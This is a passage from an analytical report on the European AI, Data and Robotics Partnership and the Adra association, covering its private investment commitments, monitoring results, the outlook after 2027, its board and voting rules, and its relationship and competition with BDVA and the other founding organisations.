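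Another partnership has reported almost that much. In the CCAM Partnership's *CCAM IKAA Summary Report 2024*, members of an association for automated driving reported €107.5 million in additional activities for one year, more than twice the EU's funding that year. Adra's target is therefore plausible, at least if its members have similar activities to report. But Adra does not seem to have published a comparable total, and the 2024 monitoring report repeats Adra's commitment of "up to" €1.3 billion without stating how much has been delivered.

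That report puts the Partnership's leverage factor at 1 in 2023, up from 0 in 2022, but marks the indicator as "too early to evaluate". A factor of 1 might mean that private money already matched public money. However, the report neither defines the factor nor gives a sum in euros, so the figure is weak evidence that Adra was meeting its commitment.

The report rates most of the other indicators as "on track", but some of these ratings are hard to justify. For papers written jointly by industry and research organisations, the 2023 result is two papers, a count that cannot be compared with the 2025 target of "25% of the co-authored papers". For projects with experiments close to the market, the 2023 result is "approx. 25%", the same as the 2025 target. This may be a real result, but it looks more like the target was entered in the results column by mistake.

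The clearer results mostly measure activity. The number of projects and actions that involved small firms and start-ups rose from 70 in 2022 to 131 in 2023. The Partnership had 108 partners, fewer than the 180 or more members Adra reported in 2026. In December 2023 Adra published a new version of the strategic agenda, with recommendations for the 2025 to 2027 work programmes. By then it had also started an annual forum with the Commission and agreed to work with EIT Digital, an EU-backed innovation network that offered European companies contacts in Silicon Valley. Adra has therefore done the advisory and community work it promised, but these results do not show how much its advice changed the calls.

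The EU pays for some of the community work through the Adra-e project, which is described in CORDIS's *AI, Data and Robotics ecosystem*. Adra cannot count such EU-funded work as an additional activity.

The interim evaluation does little to fill the gaps, because this Partnership is not among the 19 it covers in separate reports. Its findings on partnerships in general were mostly positive. They had become more open and had improved coordination in some areas, although small firms still struggled to take part. The Commission was more critical of the monitoring, which it found fragmented and sometimes dependent on one-off reporting. Better figures may come from the next monitoring report, which the Commission planned for 2026. Partnerships have to supply evidence for it, according to ERA-LEARN's *What is the Biennial Monitoring Report and how do partnerships contribute?*.

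### After 2027

The Commission continues to use the Partnership until the end of its funding period. A 2027 call on AI in robotics, published by CORDIS, "implements" the Partnership, and in it the Commission asks applicants to set aside work for cooperation with the Partnership.

No public proposal for a successor seems to exist yet. ERA-LEARN reported that in July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on phasing-out strategies for each European partnership. Such a strategy does not rule out renewal, because under the memorandum, phasing out means ending the framework programme's funding in an orderly way if the two sides do not renew the Partnership.

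The next programme, Horizon Europe 2028–2034, was under negotiation in the summer of 2026. On 26 June the Council of the EU agreed on a partial position for its talks with the European Parliament, according to ERA-LEARN. Adra cannot know what form a new partnership could take or how much its members would have to contribute until the two institutions agree on the rules.

The Commission also has to carry out a final evaluation, which can consider whether the partnership should be renewed. For this, Adra must provide a self-assessment of how far the private side has met its commitments. Adra will then need a figure for its members' contributions, and the Commission will have to decide whether that figure can include contributions from BDVA's members.

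## Who runs Adra, what is left to the BDVA, and where do their interests conflict?

Adra's members elect the board that runs the association. BDVA and the other four founders appointed the first board, but each now has one vote and no reserved seat. BDVA continues its own work on data and keeps its place in EuroHPC. It competes with Adra for members and for influence with the Commission, although the two do not seem to have had a public dispute.

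### Members and votes

Under Adra's articles of association, companies join as Industry Members, universities and research institutes as Research Members, and non-profits with members of their own, such as BDVA, as Strategic Members. All three classes can vote. Trade unions, public agencies and other interested bodies can become Associate Members, who attend the general assembly without a vote.

Each voting member has one vote, whatever its size. BDVA has more than 250 members and its membership class costs €3,000 a year, but it has the same single vote as a start-up that pays €250. Adra uses this rule to attract members. According to Adra's *FAQs*, people who rely on a founding organisation share its one vote with all its other members, while joining directly gives them "individual voting power".

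Ordinary resolutions need a majority among Industry Members and another among Research Members, so neither group can outvote the other. It is unclear how BDVA's vote is counted, because Adra's *Internal Regulations* (2021) gave every member a vote in its own category, industry or research, but did not put Strategic Members such as BDVA in either.

Adra's revised *Internal Regulations* (2025) require Strategic Members to vote for either industry or research candidates in board elections. Adra does not seem to have published a decision adopting the revision, and it is still labelled a proposal in the file name. But the application form from Adra (2025) for that June's election contains the same rule, so Adra was at least using it. BDVA therefore has to choose between the two groups, although it represents both.

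The founders have too few votes to protect the position the articles give them. A change to the articles needs two-thirds of the votes, or four-fifths if it affects Adra's purpose. If nearly all of Adra's 180 or so members can vote, the five founders together hold about 3% of the votes. Their share would be larger at a poorly attended meeting, because only members who are present or represented count.

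### From an appointed board to an elected one

The founders had much more power at the start. They appointed a founding board of 18 directors, which included Emanuela Girardi and Morten Irgens, according to CLAIRE. Edward Curry, a BDVA vice-president in 2019, was also on it, according to *AI, Data Robotics Association launches* (2021) from his research centre, Insight. This board had to agree unanimously on the annual plan, the budget, the internal regulations and any proposed change to the articles.

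Adra's articles allowed the founding board to stay until 2023, or 2024 with an extension. Members had elected a new board by about March 2023, when PAL Robotics said its chief executive had recently joined it.

An elected board must have six directors or a multiple of six. Half come from industry and half from research, and AI, data and robotics each get a third of the seats. In Adra's 2025 summary of the rules, every group of six has one industry director and one research director for each field. The articles are less strict. One of their examples is a 12-seat board on which data has three industry directors and one research director, while AI has the reverse. A third of the seats come up for election each year.

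PAL Robotics' *The AI, Data and Robotics Association* lists nine industry and nine research directors on the first elected board. Curry, a professor of data science, was one of the research directors. "Industry" was a fairly loose category. The industry directors included an adviser from the Dutch AI Coalition, and the internal regulations count even an independent research laboratory as an Industry Member if it is not part of a larger member organisation.

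BDVA has no seat of its own. Any Industry or Research Member can nominate a data expert, and Adra addressed its 2026 call for candidates only to these two classes. In practice, BDVA needs people from organisations that belong to both BDVA and Adra. euRobotics seems to have used this route, since PAL Robotics wrote that its chief executive represented the company "through euRobotics".

Monique Calisti has a similar link to BDVA, as she heads Martel, a BDVA member company. She served on Adra's board in 2021 and 2022. Members have since elected her again, according to Digital for Planet, an organisation she founded. Adra's directors have to act in Adra's best interests, so her link to BDVA does not mean that she speaks for it.

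BDVA may have had more influence through Ana García Robles, who was its secretary general in 2021. Adra lists her as one of three contacts for the task force on the strategic agenda (SRIDA). The list does not give her employer, so she may have left BDVA by then.

The elected board's rules also strongly protect minorities. The annual plan, the budget and changes to the rules need a majority in each of the six combinations of field and sector. If each combination has three directors, two industry directors for data can block the budget. One-sixth of the board can raise a "formal concern", which removes a motion from the agenda until at least the next meeting. The vice-presidents, who come equally from industry and research, can then return the motion, propose an alternative or drop it.

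These rules protect data as a field, and BDVA benefits only if the data directors share its views. The president can do little in a deadlock because the president is not a board member and has no casting vote. Marina Bill of the engineering company ABB was president under the first elected board, and Girardi, one of that board's industry directors, later succeeded her. The founders keep one small advantage, since the board can ask one of their secretaries-general to fill in if Adra has none.

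### How the 2020 plan differed

In their 2020 proposal, published by Adra, the five founders already wanted a balance between the three fields, but they planned to divide the board between large companies, small companies and research. Under the articles, small companies instead share the industry half with large ones and have no fixed number of seats. This matters to BDVA, which had more small than large companies among its members in 2019.

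The proposal also allowed for a Leaders' Group, chosen by the Commission, to supervise the Partnership's high-level strategy. Its members would have been senior figures from companies, research organisations and other bodies, such as trade unions. The articles leave out this group, and the general assembly approves Adra's strategy on the board's recommendation. Adra's members therefore have more control than the proposal suggested.

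The proposal suggested cooperation agreements between Adra and its founders, including BDVA, "when needed". The founders instead became members of Adra, which gives them a vote, but an agreement might have settled in more detail which association does what.

### What BDVA does outside Adra

According to PAL Robotics, BDVA covers data, euRobotics covers robotics, and CLAIRE, ELLIS and EurAI cover AI. But the articles do not assign these fields to anyone, and Adra's work is meant to connect them.

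Adra has working groups for standards, policy, education, healthcare, smart urban places and several uses of AI in manufacturing, but none for data alone, so companies that mainly want to work on data technology still have a reason to join the BDVA.

BDVA's clearest separate role is its membership of EuroHPC. It also had its own events, the European Big Data Value Forum and a meeting for people in EU-funded data projects. In 2020 the founders planned a new AI, Data and Robotics Forum to "complement" existing events rather than replace them, and they wanted to copy the format of BDVA's project meeting.

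The division is less clear for data spaces, which are shared systems for exchanging data between organisations. They are close to BDVA's original field, but the proposal also gave the Partnership a role in widening access to them and advising on their development, so both associations can claim an interest in them.

Adra-e, the EU-funded support project, took on much of the practical work of connecting the communities. The project summary in CORDIS's *Increasing trust and adoption of artificial intelligence, data and robotics* calls it the "operational arm of the partnership". Adra was one of the project's partners and had committed to sustaining its results.

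By June 2025 Adra-e had organised two of the annual forums, two "convergence summits" and workshops on public procurement, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. It had also produced guidelines for writing the strategic agenda, a roadmap for AI-powered robotics and 35 newsletters, and had helped manage Adra's website. These are ordinary tasks for an association, so Adra relied on EU money for some of its basic work.

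At least one event that Adra-e had helped to organise continued after that, as the European Commission's *ADRA's Future Ready 2026* announced another edition. It is less clear who pays for the rest of the work.

### How much conflict is on record?

The clearest complaint on record dates from 2019, before Adra existed, when CLAIRE said that BDVA and euRobotics did not represent the core AI community. The Adra-e partners later listed "cultural differences" and different levels of maturity between the communities as challenges, but they did not describe a particular dispute or blame anyone.

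BDVA has had no obvious public dispute with Adra or its other founders since 2021. This is only weak evidence that they get along, because Adra's directors sign non-disclosure agreements and the association makes its board minutes available only to members. The founders' separate lobbying is public, but the other conflicts discussed here are inferred from the rules and from what each association stands to gain.

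### Competition for members

Adra and BDVA both want companies and research organisations that work with data and AI. The founders planned for some overlap: in 2020 they expected organisations from the AI research communities to join the new association too. To make double membership cheaper, Adra offers founders' members a discount of up to half. Its fees in September 2025 were the same as in 2021:

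| Type of member | Full annual fee | Lowest fee with discount |
|---|---|---|
| Large company (more than 3,000 employees) | €10,000 | €5,000 |
| Mid-sized company (250 to 3,000) | €5,000 | €2,500 |
| Small or medium-sized company (fewer than 250) | €2,000 | €1,000 |
| Start-up | €250 | €125 |
| Research organisation (50 or more employees) | €2,000 | €1,000 |
| Small research organisation | €500 | €250 |
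| Strategic Member | €3,000 | No discount |
| Other, without a vote | €500 | €250 |

The discount is half of the highest fee that the member pays to any founding organisation, up to half of the Adra fee. Suppose a large company pays BDVA €6,000 a year. Its Adra fee falls by €3,000, from €10,000 to €7,000. If the company left BDVA, it would lose this discount, so it would save only €3,000 overall.

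The discount therefore helps BDVA keep its members at Adra's expense. Adra probably has little money to spare. If 180 members each paid €2,000, the full rate for a small company or a university, Adra's fee income would be €360,000 a year.

Adra has become stricter about proof that members qualify for discounts. Under its membership terms, Adra (2025) asks for invoices from the founding organisation within 30 days and may check again every two years. It did not ask for invoices under its 2021 regulations. Adra may have made the change because it had given discounts to organisations that no longer qualified, or simply to improve its bookkeeping.

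Adra tells prospective members that it "complements rather than replaces" the founders. Some evidence supports this. Martel already belonged to BDVA when it joined Adra, and described the new membership as building on the old one. euRobotics advertises its role as a founder of Adra to its own prospective members. BDVA's membership has also grown since 2021, so Adra does not seem to have drawn many members away.

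A company that wants a vote on Adra's advice to the Commission has to join Adra, and it might then decide it no longer needs the BDVA, especially if it has to cut costs. The discount reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Adra's duty to its founders

Article 2.5 requires Adra to act "in alignment with the Founding Members" and give them equal opportunity. The aim is to bring their existing activities into Adra's. The requirement made sense in 2021, when Adra had no activities of its own and the founders controlled the board. It is harder to apply now that most of Adra's members are companies and research organisations with their own votes.

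If these members wanted a large annual event on data, BDVA could object that the event would compete with its own forum. The articles do not specify whether "alignment" would require Adra to give way, or what would happen if the founders disagreed. BDVA could ask sympathetic directors to raise a formal concern, but it could not veto the event.

### Industry, research and three fields

Companies usually want technology they can deploy soon, while laboratories also want money for research that may take years to become useful. Adra's purpose includes both industrial leadership and scientific excellence. Because resolutions need separate majorities from industry and research, the two groups have to compromise, and either can block a resolution. BDVA's members include both groups, so the same conflict exists within BDVA.

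AI, data and robotics also compete for space in the same research calls. An equal share of board seats does not guarantee data an equal share of the money, because the Commission makes the final decision. The 2020 plan did not reserve a share for any field. Under that plan, a panel would set priorities, including the "funding balance", and test them with the wider community. Workshop participants would then discuss possible topics, and an editing group would write the advice for the board to approve.

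BDVA has some reason to worry that data is becoming a supporting subject in Adra's work. Recent publications listed by Adra include a policy paper on generative AI and robotics and a strategy for AI-powered robotics, and Adra-e also wrote its roadmap on that subject. None of these titles mentions data, though titles are weak evidence because both AI and robotics depend on data. BDVA can still make the case for data directly to the Commission and through EuroHPC.

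### Founders that lobby alone

Adra promises its members "one single strong voice", but its founders also make proposals of their own. The most ambitious is CLAIRE and euRobotics' *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The two associations wanted Europe to have trustworthy alternatives to foreign generative AI systems by the end of the decade. They proposed a "CERN for AI", a central facility with computing power, data and testing equipment, connected to a network of AI centres across Europe.

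CLAIRE and euRobotics estimated the cost at €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029, about 77 times the most the Commission planned to spend on the Partnership. They argued that Europe could not organise such an effort through its normal funding mechanisms, which would include partnerships like Adra's.

BDVA did not sign the proposal, although the new facility would have held large collections of data. It is unclear whether CLAIRE and euRobotics asked BDVA to join, and BDVA does not appear to have objected in public. The founders do not always divide into industry and research, since euRobotics, which calls itself industry-led, worked on the proposal with CLAIRE, a research association.

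BDVA has also lobbied alone, sending the Commission its views on the AI Regulation in August 2021, two months after Adra signed the memorandum. Adra's articles do not forbid this. The 2025 regulations only require directors to get the board's approval before signing policy papers in Adra's name.

Separate lobbying can make sense, because BDVA knows more about data policy than Adra's average member and a joint position could take months to negotiate. But if Adra's founders asked the Commission for different things, it could choose the advice it preferred, and Adra's own advice would carry less weight.

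### Other forums for AI

The founders wanted the Partnership to be "the European focal point" for AI, data and robotics. The Commission has since created other forums on AI, such as the Apply AI Alliance, which covers the adoption of AI in Europe. Companies that mainly want to follow policy or meet officials may find such a forum enough and see less reason to pay for membership in Adra, BDVA or both.

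The new forum is unlikely to replace Adra's formal role soon, because that role is based on Adra's memorandum with the Commission. The Commission and its health and digital agency also worked with Adra on the Future Ready event in 2026. Any competition is probably for companies' time and the Commission's attention, and BDVA faces it too.
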